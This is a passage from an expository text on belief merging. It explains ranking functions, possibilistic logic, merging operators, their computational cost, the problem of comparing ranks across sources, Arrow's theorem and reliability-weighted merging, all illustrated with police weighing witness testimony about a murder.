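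*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) takes the opposite position for experts who give probabilities. It requires merging to give the same result however an expert expresses the same information.

The two positions are compatible, because probabilities can express independence directly. An expert who gives p a probability of 0.9 and q a probability of 0.8 has not specified the probability that both are true. If the expert adds that it is 0.72, then p and q are independent, which is new information. In a plain belief base, adding p ∧ q to p and q adds no information, so only the division into formulas can record independence. Ranks behave like probabilities here. The lists [a, b] and [a ∧ b, a ∨ b] both give the four worlds the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, so Meyer's operators treat the two lists alike.

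### Weighted formulas

We can attach a weight to a formula instead of repeating it. In possibilistic logic, a weight is a number above 0 and up to 1, and it is the least degree of certainty that the source gives the formula. Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (2013), in *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic*, describe how a set of weighted formulas determines a possibility distribution, which gives each world a degree from 0 to 1. A world in which every formula is true has possibility 1. The possibility of any other world is 1 minus the highest weight among the formulas that are false in it.

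Chopra and colleagues note that rankings and possibility distributions are easy to translate into each other. One translation gives a world of rank n the possibility 2⁻ⁿ, so ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 become possibilities 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Adding ranks corresponds to multiplying possibilities, and taking the highest rank corresponds to taking the lowest possibility. An infinite rank corresponds to a possibility of 0.

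The weights can also be treated as ranks themselves, so that a world's rank is the highest weight among the formulas false in it, rather than the sum of those weights as in an infobase. Under this rule, the first Bill's ranks of 2, 5, 0 and 3 require three weighted formulas: (¬p, 2), (q, 3) and (¬p ∨ q, 5). The third follows from either of the others, so it adds no new belief. But without it, world 10 would have rank 3 instead of 5, and being wrong about both the coat and the car would be no worse than being wrong about the car alone.

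### Merging without listing worlds

Benferhat and colleagues give a general rule for merging weighted formulas without ranking any worlds. When ranks are merged by addition, the rule keeps every formula from both sources at its original weight. For each pair of formulas, one from each source, it also includes their disjunction, weighted by the sum of their weights. A world in which both formulas are false thus gets both penalties.

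John believes in the orange coat with firmness 3, so his only formula is (p, 3). Merging it with the first Bill's three formulas gives the following, leaving out disjunctions that are always true.

| Formula | Weight | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| p ∨ q | 6 | John's p and Bill's q |
| ¬p ∨ q | 5 | Bill |
| p | 3 | John |
| q | 3 | Bill |
| ¬p | 2 | Bill |

A program reads down this table until the formulas contradict one another, which happens at weight 2. This weight, called the inconsistency degree, equals K, the lowest total any world received when we added the ranks directly. The police believe whatever follows from the formulas above weight 2, including the orange coat and the pink Mercedes.

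To calculate how firmly they believe something, the program finds the highest weight w such that the formulas weighted w or more imply it, then subtracts the inconsistency degree. The first two formulas together imply q, so the firmness for the Mercedes is 5 − 2 = 3. For the orange coat it is 3 − 2 = 1. Adding the ranks of the worlds gave the same two numbers.

Merging by the maximum is simpler still, because it pools the weighted formulas. But it can lose beliefs unrelated to the conflict. If one source has (¬p, 6) and (q, 5) and the other has (p, 7) and (q, 5), the inconsistency degree is 6, so the police lose their belief in the Mercedes even though both sources share it. Researchers call this the drowning effect.

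Addition keeps the Mercedes here, but Benferhat and colleagues show that it too can drown shared beliefs. To adapt their example, suppose an optimist has the formulas (a, 5), (b, 5) and (a ∨ b, 12), a pessimist has (¬a, 5), (¬b, 5) and (¬a ∨ ¬b, 12), and both have (c, 1). The lowest total is 10, when exactly one of A and B rises, whether or not C does. The shared belief c is lost because each expert has already made a mistake of weight 5 and only each expert's largest mistake counts. An infobase would keep c because it adds up each source's mistakes.

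When two sources are fully certain of contradictory things, drowning is complete and only tautologies follow. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) replaces the underlying classical logic with one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. This makes it possible to measure separately how far a set of weighted formulas contradicts itself and how far it is trivial, meaning that everything follows from it.

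Qi, Du and colleagues (2012), in *Merging Knowledge Bases in Possibilistic Logic by Lexicographic Aggregation*, avoid losing the Mercedes in the two-source case by comparing all of a world's possibilities in order. As they define it, the comparison starts with the highest possibilities, which makes it the refined minimum-based operator. This operator can drop a formula whose weight exceeds the inconsistency degree, although they state that it keeps every such formula. For example, if one source gives p a weight of 0.9 and two others give ¬p a weight of 0.5, the inconsistency degree is 0.5, so p should be kept. The operator instead selects ¬p, which is fully possible according to two sources. Starting with the lowest possibilities, as GMax does, would keep every formula whose weight exceeds the inconsistency degree.

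Their operator returns a plain belief base, and they warn against using it for repeated merging. An example from Benferhat and colleagues shows how dropping the weights can make the result depend on the order of merging. John has (p, 0.8), Bill has (¬p, 0.5) and (q, 0.4), and a third witness has (q, 0.3). A clerk merges two sources at a time and records each result as certain. If he starts with John and Bill, he concludes that the coat was orange. If he starts with Bill and the third witness, he concludes that it was dark, because he has recorded Bill's weak testimony as certain. Keeping all the weighted formulas, even those below the inconsistency degree, prevents this. In *Encoding Information Fusion in Possibilistic Logic*, Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues show that methods for merging plain belief bases also fit into this framework, so their results can keep priorities for the next merge.

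### The cost of computing

Merging can take a lot of computation even when the program avoids listing worlds. With ten sources of five weighted formulas each, merging by addition can produce 6¹⁰ − 1 formulas, more than 60 million, before the program removes redundant ones. Merging by maximum produces only 50, because it just pools the sources' formulas.

In *Syntactic Representations of Semantic Merging Operations*, Meyer, Ghose and Chopra (2002) start from partitions, which group the worlds by rank and describe each group with a formula. Their general method takes time proportional to the number of sources multiplied by the product of the partitions' sizes. For ten sources with four ranks each, that is about ten million steps. They prove that no method does better for lexicographic operators, but some other operators are much faster on weighted formulas.

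Joining infobases requires no new formulas, but drawing conclusions from the joint list is still hard. Suppose the list contains 1,000 formulas. To find the smallest number that a permitted world can make false, a program can check whether any permitted world makes at most 500 false, then keep halving the range. This takes about ten checks. One more check determines whether a given statement is false in any of the permitted worlds that reach this minimum. Each check is a satisfiability problem, and no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time.

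Konieczny and colleagues prove that this strategy works for all their two-step operators whose distances and combining rules are easy to compute, although large weights can require more questions. The extra step within each source does not move the problem into a harder general class. The older methods, which use all the maximal consistent subsets, are in a higher class, so they are harder in the worst case than counting false formulas. But any operator that satisfies IC1 and IC2 still has to solve satisfiability problems.

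In *Cost-Based Semantics for Querying Inconsistent Weighted Knowledge Bases*, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Jean (2024) apply the same idea to databases with general rules. They give each rule and fact a weight, which is infinite if nothing may override it. The cost of a world depends on the weights of the rules and facts it violates. An answer to a query is certain if it holds in every world of lowest cost, and possible if it holds in at least one. They determine how hard it is to find such answers in several description logics, which are formal languages for stating rules about classes of things.

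*Data Complexity of Querying Description Logic Knowledge Bases under Cost-Based Semantics* (2025) studies how the difficulty of answering queries grows with the number of facts. It also suggests ordering candidate answers by how badly they conflict with the database. If we measure an answer's conflict by the lowest cost of any world in which it holds, the measure is, apart from normalisation, Spohn's rank for the proposition that the answer holds.

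## Whether ranks from different sources can be compared

Adding two witnesses' ranks makes sense only if a rank of 2 means the same degree of disbelief for both. The comparison of operators assumed this common scale. Without it, the police can reach the wrong conclusion even when all the witnesses are honest and independent.

Suppose witness C measures disbelief in units half the size of A's and B's. C then reports ranks of 6, 2, 0 and 4 for worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00, instead of 3, 1, 0 and 2. C's beliefs are the same on either scale. C believes that the coat was dark and the car was a pink Mercedes, and would conclude that the car was not a pink Mercedes on learning that the coat was orange.

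| World | A | B | C | Sum | Sum, C doubled | Maximum | Maximum, C doubled | Maximum, C tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 01 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 00 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Doubling C's ranks changes the sum's selection from 11 to 01, so the police suspect Ed instead of Jeff. Raising the original ranks by only a third makes 11 and 01 tie, and the police then have no opinion about the coat. Doubling also changes GMax's selection from 10 to 01. It does not affect the plain maximum, but tripling C's ranks removes 10 and leaves only 01.

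If a mistake about C's unit doubles C's ranks, the sums are the same as if C's statement had been counted twice because of a duplicate file. Duplicates don't affect the maximum, but mistakes about units can.

The minimum-based operator keeps 11 and 01 whatever the units, because a rank of 0 stays 0 when we multiply it. The refined version always selects 11 over 01, because two witnesses rank 11 at 0 and only one ranks 01 at 0. But if a fourth witness repeats C's ranks, each world has two ranks of 0, and the result depends on the units again. World 01 then wins because its non-zero ranks are lower, but doubling A's and B's ranks would make 11 win instead.

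### What could fix the unit

We cannot tell from C's own beliefs what unit C's ranks are in. Even the method Spohn developed with Matthias Hild for measuring ranks determines them only up to multiplication by a constant.

Chopra and colleagues consider a common scale crucial for merging. They suggest that, in practice, the sources can agree on a worst rank, P, that none of them will exceed, though no source has to use it.

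They point out a difficulty with converting existing ranks. Suppose one source uses only the ranks 0 and 1, while another uses 0, 1 and 2. If P is 5, the six ranks from 0 to 5 are divided evenly among the ranks each source started with, so the second source's 1 has to become either 2 or 3. The source may have no information that favours either, but the choice can affect the result. Suppose the first source gives Jeff 0 and Ed 1, the second gives Ed 0 and Jeff 1, and the first source's 1 becomes 3. If the second source's 1 becomes 2, Jeff is the more plausible suspect, with a combined rank of 2 to Ed's 3. If it becomes 3, the two tie.

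More seriously, P limits the ranks without giving them a meaning. If P is 6, C's doubled ranks are as acceptable as the original ones. The police could require every source to stretch its ranks until its least plausible world has rank P, but this would erase real differences in conviction. A witness who slightly favours a dark coat would count as much as one who stood next to the murderer and is nearly certain that the coat was orange. The weight of C's opinion about the coat would also depend on how implausible C finds its least plausible world.

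Huber gives the unit of rank a meaning by counting the independent, minimally reliable sources it would take to make someone give up a disbelief. But this makes C's ranks comparable with A's only if both have the same standard of minimal reliability. If C is twice as suspicious of strangers as A, C needs twice as many of them to give up an equally firm disbelief, and so C's disbelief gets twice the rank of A's.

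The count works better if the police do it themselves. They can ask how many minimally reliable witnesses C's testimony is worth to them, and likewise for A's and B's. All the ranks are then in one unit because the police assigned them all. However, the ranks now measure how strong each testimony is as evidence for the police, as in Shenoy's version of Spohn's rule, and no longer how firmly C disbelieves anything. I think this is the best way to understand the numbers when the question is one of fact, but it means the police have to supply the common scale by judging the witnesses.

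Past performance can help the police compare the witnesses' ranks. If the possibilities that C ranks 2 turn out to be true about as often as those that A ranks 1, the police should halve C's ranks. Engineers can collect such records for sensors, but the police rarely have them for murder witnesses.

### Merging without a common scale

In *An Analysis of Sum-Based Incommensurable Belief Base Merging*, Benferhat, Lagrue and Rossit (2009) study merging by sum when nobody knows how the sources' scales compare. They consider every replacement of the ranks that preserves each source's own order. They place one world ahead of another only if it comes out ahead by sum under all these replacements.

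They prove that this happens only when every source finds the first world at least as plausible as the second, and at least one finds it strictly more plausible. If even one source finds the second world more plausible, we can multiply that source's ranks until it outweighs all the others, so the result is the same if we allow only multiplication. Measuring the proportions between each source's ranks, as Hild and Spohn's method does, would therefore not make this cautious version of the sum more informative.

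For A, B and C, only world 00 is eliminated, which all three find less plausible than 10 and 01. The police are left with 11, 10 and 01, so they no longer believe in the pink Mercedes, although every witness does. World 10 remains because some choice of units gives it the lowest total. For example, if we multiply A's ranks by 5 and C's by 4 and leave B's unchanged, the totals for worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 are 12, 11, 12 and 26.

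Repetition no longer has any effect either, because however many witnesses agree with A, C's opinion outweighs theirs on some scale. Benferhat and colleagues call this surprising, since the sum is the standard majority operator.

In return, the cautious method satisfies both the fairness postulate and the consensus condition, which requires the result to be consistent with each source's beliefs. Benferhat, Lagrue and Rossit (2014), in *Sum-based weighted belief base merging*, state that no single scale can satisfy both. With a single scale, consensus fails because an extra source on one side breaks a tie, as happens with plain belief bases.

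The method also works with merging operators other than the sum. *An Egalitarist Fusion of Incommensurable Ranked Belief Bases under Constraints* (Benferhat, Lagrue and Rossit, 2007) applies it to egalitarian merging, which tries to limit how dissatisfied any one source is, and obtains a similar order based on agreement.

Partial knowledge of the scales can help. An upper limit on the ranks restores the influence of a majority, because one source can no longer outweigh any number of opponents. But a limit of 3 would not help the police with A, B and C. A and C each use 1, 2 and 3, so their ranks cannot change. B uses only 2 and 3, which could become 1 and 2, and then 11, 10 and 01 would all total 3.

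The sources may instead share a unit but differ in how far their disbelieved worlds lie above 0. Each source may then add its own constant to all its positive ranks. The 2009 paper proves that one world comes ahead of another if its original total is lower and every source that ranks the second world 0 also ranks the first 0. World 11 now beats 10, because its total is lower and no witness ranks 10 at 0. It does not beat 01, because C ranks 01 at 0 but not 11. The police are left with 11 and 01, so they keep their belief in the Mercedes.

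### Arrow's theorem

If the numbers are not comparable, an operator could ignore them and use only each source's order of the worlds. Social choice theorists had studied how to combine such orders for preferences. One obstacle, known since the eighteenth century, is Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three witnesses order the suspects as follows.

| | Most plausible | Second | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
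| First witness | Jeff | Ed | Tom |
| Second witness | Ed | Tom | Jeff |
| Third witness | Tom | Jeff | Ed |

Two of the three find Jeff more plausible than Ed, two find Ed more plausible than Tom, and two find Tom more plausible than Jeff. If the police settle each comparison by majority, their conclusions form a cycle, so no suspect is the most plausible.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other method has some defect too. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann list Arrow's five conditions in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* and point out that the same problem arises for beliefs. The conditions for plausibility are as follows.

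| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Restricted range | The result puts all the worlds in a single order, with ties allowed and no circles. |
| Unrestricted domain | The operator accepts any combination of such orders from the sources. |
| Pareto principle | If every source finds v more plausible than w, so does the result. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the result compares v and w depends only on how each source compares v and w. |
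| Non-dictatorship | No source's strict comparisons always prevail, whatever the others think. |

If there are at least three worlds and at least two sources, no operator satisfies all five conditions. The Pareto principle is the unanimity condition. Majority voting on pairs satisfies every condition except restricted range.

Independence is the least obvious of the five. Suppose the police count how many places each suspect is from the top of each witness's order and add the results. One witness orders the suspects Jeff, Ed, Tom, and the other orders them Ed, Jeff, Tom. Jeff and Ed each have a total of 1, so they tie. Then the second witness moves Tom up one place, giving Ed, Tom, Jeff. Jeff's total rises to 2, so Ed becomes the chief suspect. Independence forbids this change, because each witness still ranks Jeff and Ed in the same order as before.

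Tom's position is only weak evidence of the gap a witness sees between Ed and Jeff, so it does little to defend the police. A witness who puts Tom between them may see a larger gap than one who puts them next to each other, but she may simply have changed her mind about Tom.

### Do rankings escape the theorem?

Chopra and colleagues argue that Arrow's result does not apply to merging when sources supply ranks. Their definition of a merging operator includes counterparts of Arrow's first two conditions. The Pareto principle is their condition Δ5, and non-dictatorship follows from Δ3, which requires that the order of the sources make no difference. They replace independence with Δ1, which requires that the merged rank of a world depend only on the ranks the sources give that world. The sum and the maximum both satisfy all their conditions, so the conditions are compatible.

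They defend the replacement with a numerical example. Two sources rank v and w in one of two ways.

| | First source | Second source | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: v | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First case: w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second case: v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second case: w | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In both cases the first source ranks v as more plausible than w, and the second does the reverse. The maximum makes w more plausible in the first case and v in the second, so it violates Arrow's independence condition, even though it calculates each world's number without considering any other world. Chopra and colleagues conclude that Arrow's condition is stronger than the intuition behind it, and suspect that this may partly explain the impossibility results in voting theory. A voter who gives Bush rank 10 and Gore rank 5 can give Nader rank 2 when Nader joins the race, without reconsidering the other two.

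The example separates two ideas of independence, but Δ1 is easier to satisfy only because the sources share a common scale. Suppose an operator satisfies Δ1, and its order of the worlds stays the same whenever a source replaces its ranks with others in the same order. Take two profiles in which each source orders v and w the same way. We can change each source's ranks for v and w from those in the first profile to those in the second without changing how that source orders them. By Δ1, the ranks of other worlds don't affect how the result orders v and w. The result must therefore order v and w the same way in both profiles. This is Arrow's independence condition, so the theorem applies again.

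Doubling C's ranks, for example, doesn't change how any witness compares any two worlds, so an operator that satisfied Arrow's condition would give the same order as before. The sum depends on the strength of C's opinion, so it must also depend on C's unit.

Social choice theorists already knew that results like Arrow's do not hold when different people's utilities can be compared. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Amartya Sen, and say they mean only to show that reasonable merging operators exist, not to challenge the results in social choice theory. They are right that such operators exist. But contrary to their claim, limiting the ranks to an agreed maximum does not solve the problem of choosing a unit, because C's ranks are compatible with the limit in either unit.

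A limited middle position is possible if we know the proportions within each source's ranking but not the units. For example, an operator could put worlds that more sources rank 0 ahead of worlds that fewer sources rank 0, and order the worlds that no source ranks 0 by the product of their ranks, lowest first. Doubling C's ranks doubles all these products, so their order doesn't change. This operator satisfies the unanimity condition and has no dictator. For A, B and C, it puts 11 first, followed by 01, 10 (product 2) and 00 (product 18).

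This method weighs evidence poorly, however. If John gives a dark coat rank 20 and Bill gives an orange coat rank 1, each colour has rank 0 from one witness, so they tie. Any operator that treats the sources alike and whose result doesn't depend on the units must also produce a tie, because changing the units could make John's 20 and Bill's 1 equal. To side with John, the police need to know that his 20 is much more than Bill's 1.

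### A dictator among rankings

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that Arrow's problem also arises for ranking functions if we keep his original idea of independence. Their theorem concerns epistemic states, which are representations that determine what a source believes and may contain further information. Examples include plausibility orderings, ranking functions and some systems of conditional beliefs.

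They begin with four basic postulates, which ensure that each profile has an order of the worlds and that the merged beliefs are the most plausible worlds the constraint permits. They then add Arrow's Pareto and Independence conditions and a third, Standard Domain, under which a source's epistemic state can put any three worlds in any order, with or without ties. They also assume at least four worlds.

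Under every operator that meets these conditions, each finite group of sources has a dictator. Whenever the dictator ranks one world as strictly more plausible than another, so does the merged result. The other sources can still decide between worlds that the dictator ranks equally. In one of the paper's examples, the operator follows a single source and breaks that source's ties using the sum of all the sources' ranks.

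A group is decisive if one world is more plausible than another in the result whenever all the group's members rank it so. The proof looks for the smallest decisive group. Its first step shows that a group is decisive if it prevails on even one pair when everyone else holds the opposite view. Suppose a group prevails in this way on Jeff over Ed. Let its members rank Jeff first, Ed second and Tom third, and let everyone else put Ed first. The result puts Jeff ahead of Ed because the group prevails, and Ed ahead of Tom because everyone agrees. It therefore puts Jeff ahead of Tom, however the others compare those two. By Independence, the group then prevails on Jeff over Tom in every profile. Similar steps show that it prevails on every other pair.

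The rest of the proof uses the orders from Condorcet's paradox.

1. By Pareto, all the sources together are decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group. Suppose it has at least two members, one of whom is John.
2. Let John order the suspects Jeff, Ed, Tom. Let the rest of the group order them Ed, Tom, Jeff, and everyone outside it Tom, Jeff, Ed.
3. The whole group finds Ed more plausible than Tom, so the result does too.
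4. If the result put Ed ahead of Jeff, the rest of the group would have prevailed against John and all the outsiders. They would then be decisive without John, but no smaller group can be.
5. So Jeff is at least as plausible as Ed, and is therefore ahead of Tom. But John is the only source who finds Jeff more plausible than Tom, so John alone would be decisive. This is also impossible.
6. The smallest decisive group therefore has only one member, who is a dictator.

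The theorem is consistent with the 2006 result because the sum and the maximum violate Independence, though they satisfy Standard Domain and Pareto and have no dictator. The theorem covers ranking functions because Independence prevents an operator from using the distances between worlds. I see no reason to accept this restriction for beliefs when those distances are comparable, since it would require the police to treat a nearly certain witness like one who is guessing.

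Merging plain belief bases avoids the theorem for a different reason. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez show that with two atoms, the fifteen consistent bases that differ in meaning are too few for Standard Domain. Let the four worlds be x, y, z and u. Nine orders of x, y and z have a single world on top, because there are three choices for that world and the other two can come in either order or tie. A base puts its own models ahead of all other worlds, so only seven bases can produce such an order. Three have x, y or z as their only model, three have one of these together with u, and one has u alone. Each base determines just one order, so at least two of the nine orders are not produced by any base.

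### Recording the conflict

Arrow's first condition requires a complete order of the worlds, so an operator has to place one of any two worlds above the other or tie them, even when the sources disagree. Social choice theorists had tried weakening this condition by requiring strict preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann object that such ties are hard to interpret. If someone enjoys plums as much as mangoes, and mangoes as much as peaches, we expect her to enjoy plums as much as peaches.

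The cautious version of the sum has the same problem if we read its undecided comparisons as ties. For A, B and C, 11 would tie with both 10 and 00, although 10 is ahead of 00.

Maynard-Reid and Lehmann point out that a tie can mean either indifference or conflict. If everyone in a group is indifferent between two films and a passer-by recommends one, the group may as well choose it. But if half the group strongly wants one film and half wants the other, the passer-by's opinion should carry less weight. They propose recording reasons for finding one world more likely than another. The merged state is then agnostic about two worlds if there is no reason either way, and in conflict about them if there are reasons both ways.

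In a state of this kind, reasons must be transitive and modular. Transitivity means that a reason to put v ahead of w and a reason to put w ahead of u together give a reason to put v ahead of u. Modularity means that if there is a reason to put v ahead of w, then for any third world u there is a reason to put v ahead of u or a reason to put u ahead of w. Given transitivity, reasons are modular exactly when agnosticism is transitive too. The worlds then fall into ordered levels, and within each level the state is either agnostic about all the worlds or in conflict about all of them.

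To merge equally credible sources, we collect all their reasons and add whatever follows by transitivity. Suppose John ranks the suspects with Jeff first, Ed second and Tom third, while Bill ranks Ed first, Jeff second and Tom third. The merged state puts Jeff and Ed on the same level, in conflict, and Tom on the level below. A third witness who slightly favours Jeff over Ed doesn't change the result. If John and Bill had both been undecided between Jeff and Ed, the third witness would have put Jeff ahead.

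Maynard-Reid and Lehmann have to modify Arrow's five conditions for their method to satisfy them all. Under their Pareto principle, if every source finds v more likely than w, the result must contain a reason to favor v over w, but it may also contain a reason to favor w over v. Independence applies only to pairs of worlds that are not in conflict. Non-dictatorship means that no source's opinions always enter the result uncontested.

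These changes have a considerable drawback. A finds 11 the most plausible world and C finds it the least plausible, so there are reasons to put 11 both ahead of and behind every other world. By transitivity, all four worlds are then in conflict, including 10 and 00, even though all three witnesses find 10 more plausible than 00. C's reason for putting 00 ahead of 11 and A's reason for putting 11 ahead of 10 combine into a reason for putting 00 ahead of 10, which no witness holds. Further witnesses, even a hundred who agree with A, cannot remove the conflict, because the method only adds reasons.

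The method needs no common scale, since it never uses numbers. Repeating a witness has no effect, and the police can merge equally credible sources in any order or grouping. But it resolves a conflict only when some sources are more credible than others. In the paper's main example, a robot in space loses contact with a feedback system on Earth and needs to know whether that system has failed or that system's data has overloaded another one. The programmer is sure the feedback program cannot fail, the manager has outdated information that it is working, and the technician knows it has crashed. If the robot trusts all three equally, it ends up in conflict about everything. If it trusts the technician most, it correctly concludes the feedback system has failed. It also records that the other two disagree about whether a working system would have caused an overload.

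## Which source should give way

The robot in space reached a useful conclusion only when it trusted the technician more than the programmer and the manager. If the police know which witness is most reliable, they too can favor that witness when the accounts conflict. If they don't know, they can look for conclusions that hold no matter which witness is most reliable, or use the pattern of disagreement to decide whose account should give way.

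### Following the most reliable source

Meyer defines a lexicographic operator for sources listed from the most to the least reliable. It compares two worlds by the first source's ranks, then by the second source's if those are equal, and so on, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. It generalises a proposal by Abhaya Nayak, who merged two rankings by using one to break the other's ties. GMax and GMin also use dictionary order, but they first sort each world's ranks by size, so the result doesn't depend on which source gave which rank.

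Suppose the police trust C most, then A, then B. The four worlds from the comparison of operators then come out as follows.

| World | Coat | Car | Ranks from C, A, B | Place in Meyer's list | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | dark | pink Mercedes | 0, 2, 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | orange | other | 1, 1, 2 | 22 | 12 |
| 00 | dark | other | 2, 3, 3 | 47 | 37 |
| 11 | orange | pink Mercedes | 3, 0, 0 | 48 | 38 |

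The police believe that the coat was dark and the car was a pink Mercedes. C ranks no two worlds equally, so A and B have no influence. With B first and C second, the order would be 11, 01, 10, 00, because B ranks 10 and 01 equally and C breaks the tie.

The operator satisfies all six of Meyer's conditions, E1 to E6, but not (Comm), since the order of the sources matters. It needs no common scale because it uses only each source's order of the worlds. In Arrow's terms, the first source is a dictator. This is reasonable for a question of fact if the first source is much more reliable than the rest, though it would be objectionable in an election.

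How much more reliable a source has to be to outweigh the others depends on how many disagree with it. Suppose A and B say that the coat was orange, C says that it was dark, and their mistakes are independent. If C is right 90 per cent of the time, C's report multiplies the odds of a dark coat by 9. If A and B are each right 70 per cent of the time, their reports together multiply the odds of an orange coat by 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4, so the police should side with C. A third, equally reliable witness who agreed with A and B would raise this to about 12.7, and the police should then conclude that the coat was orange. The lexicographic operator would still favour C's report, however many such witnesses there were.

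### Weighting the sources

Weighted merging multiplies each source's ranks by a positive number that represents its reliability, then adds the results. With a weight of 2 for C and 1 for the others, 01 wins here too. But with this method, the less reliable witnesses can still together outweigh C. If C's weight is below 4/3, 11 wins. The whole merged order agrees with C's only if C's weight is above 6.

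The lexicographic operator is an extreme case of weighting. Three sources using ranks from 0 to 3 can produce 64 combinations, and each combination's place in Meyer's list is 16 times the first source's rank, plus 4 times the second's, plus the third's. For world 10 this is 16 + 4 + 2 = 22. The weights are so unequal that a difference of 1 in an earlier source's rank outweighs any differences in the ranks from later sources. If the ranks went up to 9, the weights would have to be 100, 10 and 1. The merged ranks therefore depend on the length of the ranking scale as well as on the evidence, as they do for the other operators that take ranks from positions in a list.

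Weights have their own drawback, because someone has to supply them. Doubling C's ranks because C is reliable is the same arithmetic as converting them to a different unit, so the police have to settle on a common scale before a weight means anything.

As a compromise, the police can sort the sources into groups of roughly equal reliability, merge each group with an operator for equal sources, and then combine the groups lexicographically. Suppose A and B form the top group and C is alone in the second. The maximum of A's and B's ranks is 0, 2, 2 and 3, and C breaks the tie between 10 and 01 in favour of 01. The combined method satisfies the unanimity condition if the operator used within the groups does, because the top group already settles any comparison on which all the sources agree.

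### Revision as merging with priorities

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang's *Iterated revision as prioritized merging* treats a sequence of revisions as a merging problem in which later information takes priority over earlier information. Liberatore's *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* (2016) likewise equates iterated revision with merging sources of unequal reliability.

Bill's original order was 01, 11, 00, 10, and he then learned that the coat was orange. We can treat this news as a source that ranks both orange-coat worlds 0 and both dark-coat worlds 1, and list it ahead of Bill's old ranking. The lexicographic operator then gives 11, 10, 01, 00. This procedure is the first of the two rules that Spohn rejected. Using it to merge sources means treating each new report as more reliable than everything before it put together.

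The assumption that newer information should take priority fits some cases and not others. A gauge's readings just after recalibration should take priority over its earlier ones. But when three friends leave phone messages about a party, a later caller is not more reliable just for calling later, so the messages should have equal priority when merged.

Revising a whole order of worlds also avoids a fault of revising belief bases, which in the snake example lost the least trusted expert's claim that snakes have no wings. An order of worlds preserves that claim. After the second expert says that snakes fly and wingless things do not, the most plausible world is one where snakes have wings and fly. The second expert's claims cannot all be true in any world where snakes do not fly, so among those worlds the wingless one stays ahead of the winged one. When the third expert rules out flying, the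 wingless world comes first.

### Several pieces of news at once

Sometimes several pieces of information arrive together and none has priority. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. An engineer with no opinion about either comes to believe that both work, then learns that the multiplier is broken. She should still believe that the adder works.

If she first revises by the single statement "both work" and then learns that the multiplier is broken, she may lose her belief that the adder works. One of Darwiche and Pearl's conditions requires that when a second report contradicts the first, the result be the same as if she had never received the first. "The multiplier is broken" contradicts "both work", so she would have no opinion about the adder. Delgrande and Jin concluded that she should revise by a set of two statements instead of by their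 conjunction.

Chandler and Booth (2025) turn this into a merging problem in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*. The engineer revises her original order by each statement separately, then merges the two resulting orders. Their preferred merging method puts the best worlds from every order on the first level, the best remaining worlds from every order on the second, and so on. Finally, she revises by the conjunction so that she believes both statements.

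| Adder | Multiplier | Revised by "the adder works" | Revised by "the multiplier works" | Merged | After the final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| works | broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| broken | works | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| broken | broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When she learns that the multiplier is broken, the best remaining world is the one where the adder works. Applying the merging step to witnesses A, B and C puts 11 and 01 first, then 10, then 00, the same order that the minimum-based operator gives.

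Delgrande and Jin also proposed a stronger condition, which requires the engineer to keep her belief that the adder works whenever that belief is consistent with the news about the multiplier. Chandler and Booth object that she may be convinced a friend has arranged for the two parts to work or fail together. She should then conclude that the adder is broken too, even though it is logically possible that only the multiplier is. They also criticise Delgrande and Jin's construction, which uses Spohn's ranking functions, as complicated and resting on poorly understood foundations.

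But ranks do well on this example. Suppose the engineer has separate evidence of force 1 that each part works. If she starts with no opinion, adding the evidence gives exactly the ranks in the last column. If she starts by disbelieving with firmness 3 that only one part works, the four ranks become 0, 4, 4 and 2, and on learning that the multiplier is broken she concludes that the adder is too. If the evidence for the adder had force 5, she would conclude that it works despite what her friend did. Chandler and Booth's method cannot compare these strengths because it uses only orders. Its answer depends on the rule she uses for the separate revisions. If the rule moves only the best world where the news is true to the front, the friend's arrangement prevails. If it moves all such worlds, the evidence for the adder prevails.

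### When nobody knows who is reliable

Liberatore (2021), in *Merging with unknown reliability*, argues that treating sources of unknown reliability as equally reliable is right for preferences but wrong for beliefs. A group choosing a film can give everyone an equal say because that is fair, but one witness may be more accurate than another, and fairness is no reason to assume otherwise.

His main example involves three scenarios and two sources. Here the scenarios are that Jeff, Tom or Ed is the murderer.

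| Suspect | First source | Second source | Sum | Sum with the first source doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Police who assume their sources are equally reliable suspect only Tom. They then learn that the first source is twice as reliable as the second. This new information is consistent with what they knew, since they knew nothing about the sources' reliability. But it makes their conclusion less precise, because they can no longer decide between Tom and Ed.

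A defender of equal weights could reply that people often lose a conclusion when the working assumption behind it is refuted, and that this is what happened to the police when the news refuted equality. This seems right, so the example does not show that equal weighting is incoherent. But equality is still a substantive assumption, as the example shows, and ignorance is a poor reason for making it.

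Liberatore instead considers every possible assignment of positive weights. A world stays possible if it has the lowest weighted total under at least one assignment, and the police believe only what is true in all such worlds. Jeff has the lowest total if the second source is at least twice as reliable as the first, Ed if the first is at least twice as reliable as the second, and Tom in between, so all three remain suspects at first. Learning that the first source is exactly twice as reliable as the second clears Jeff.

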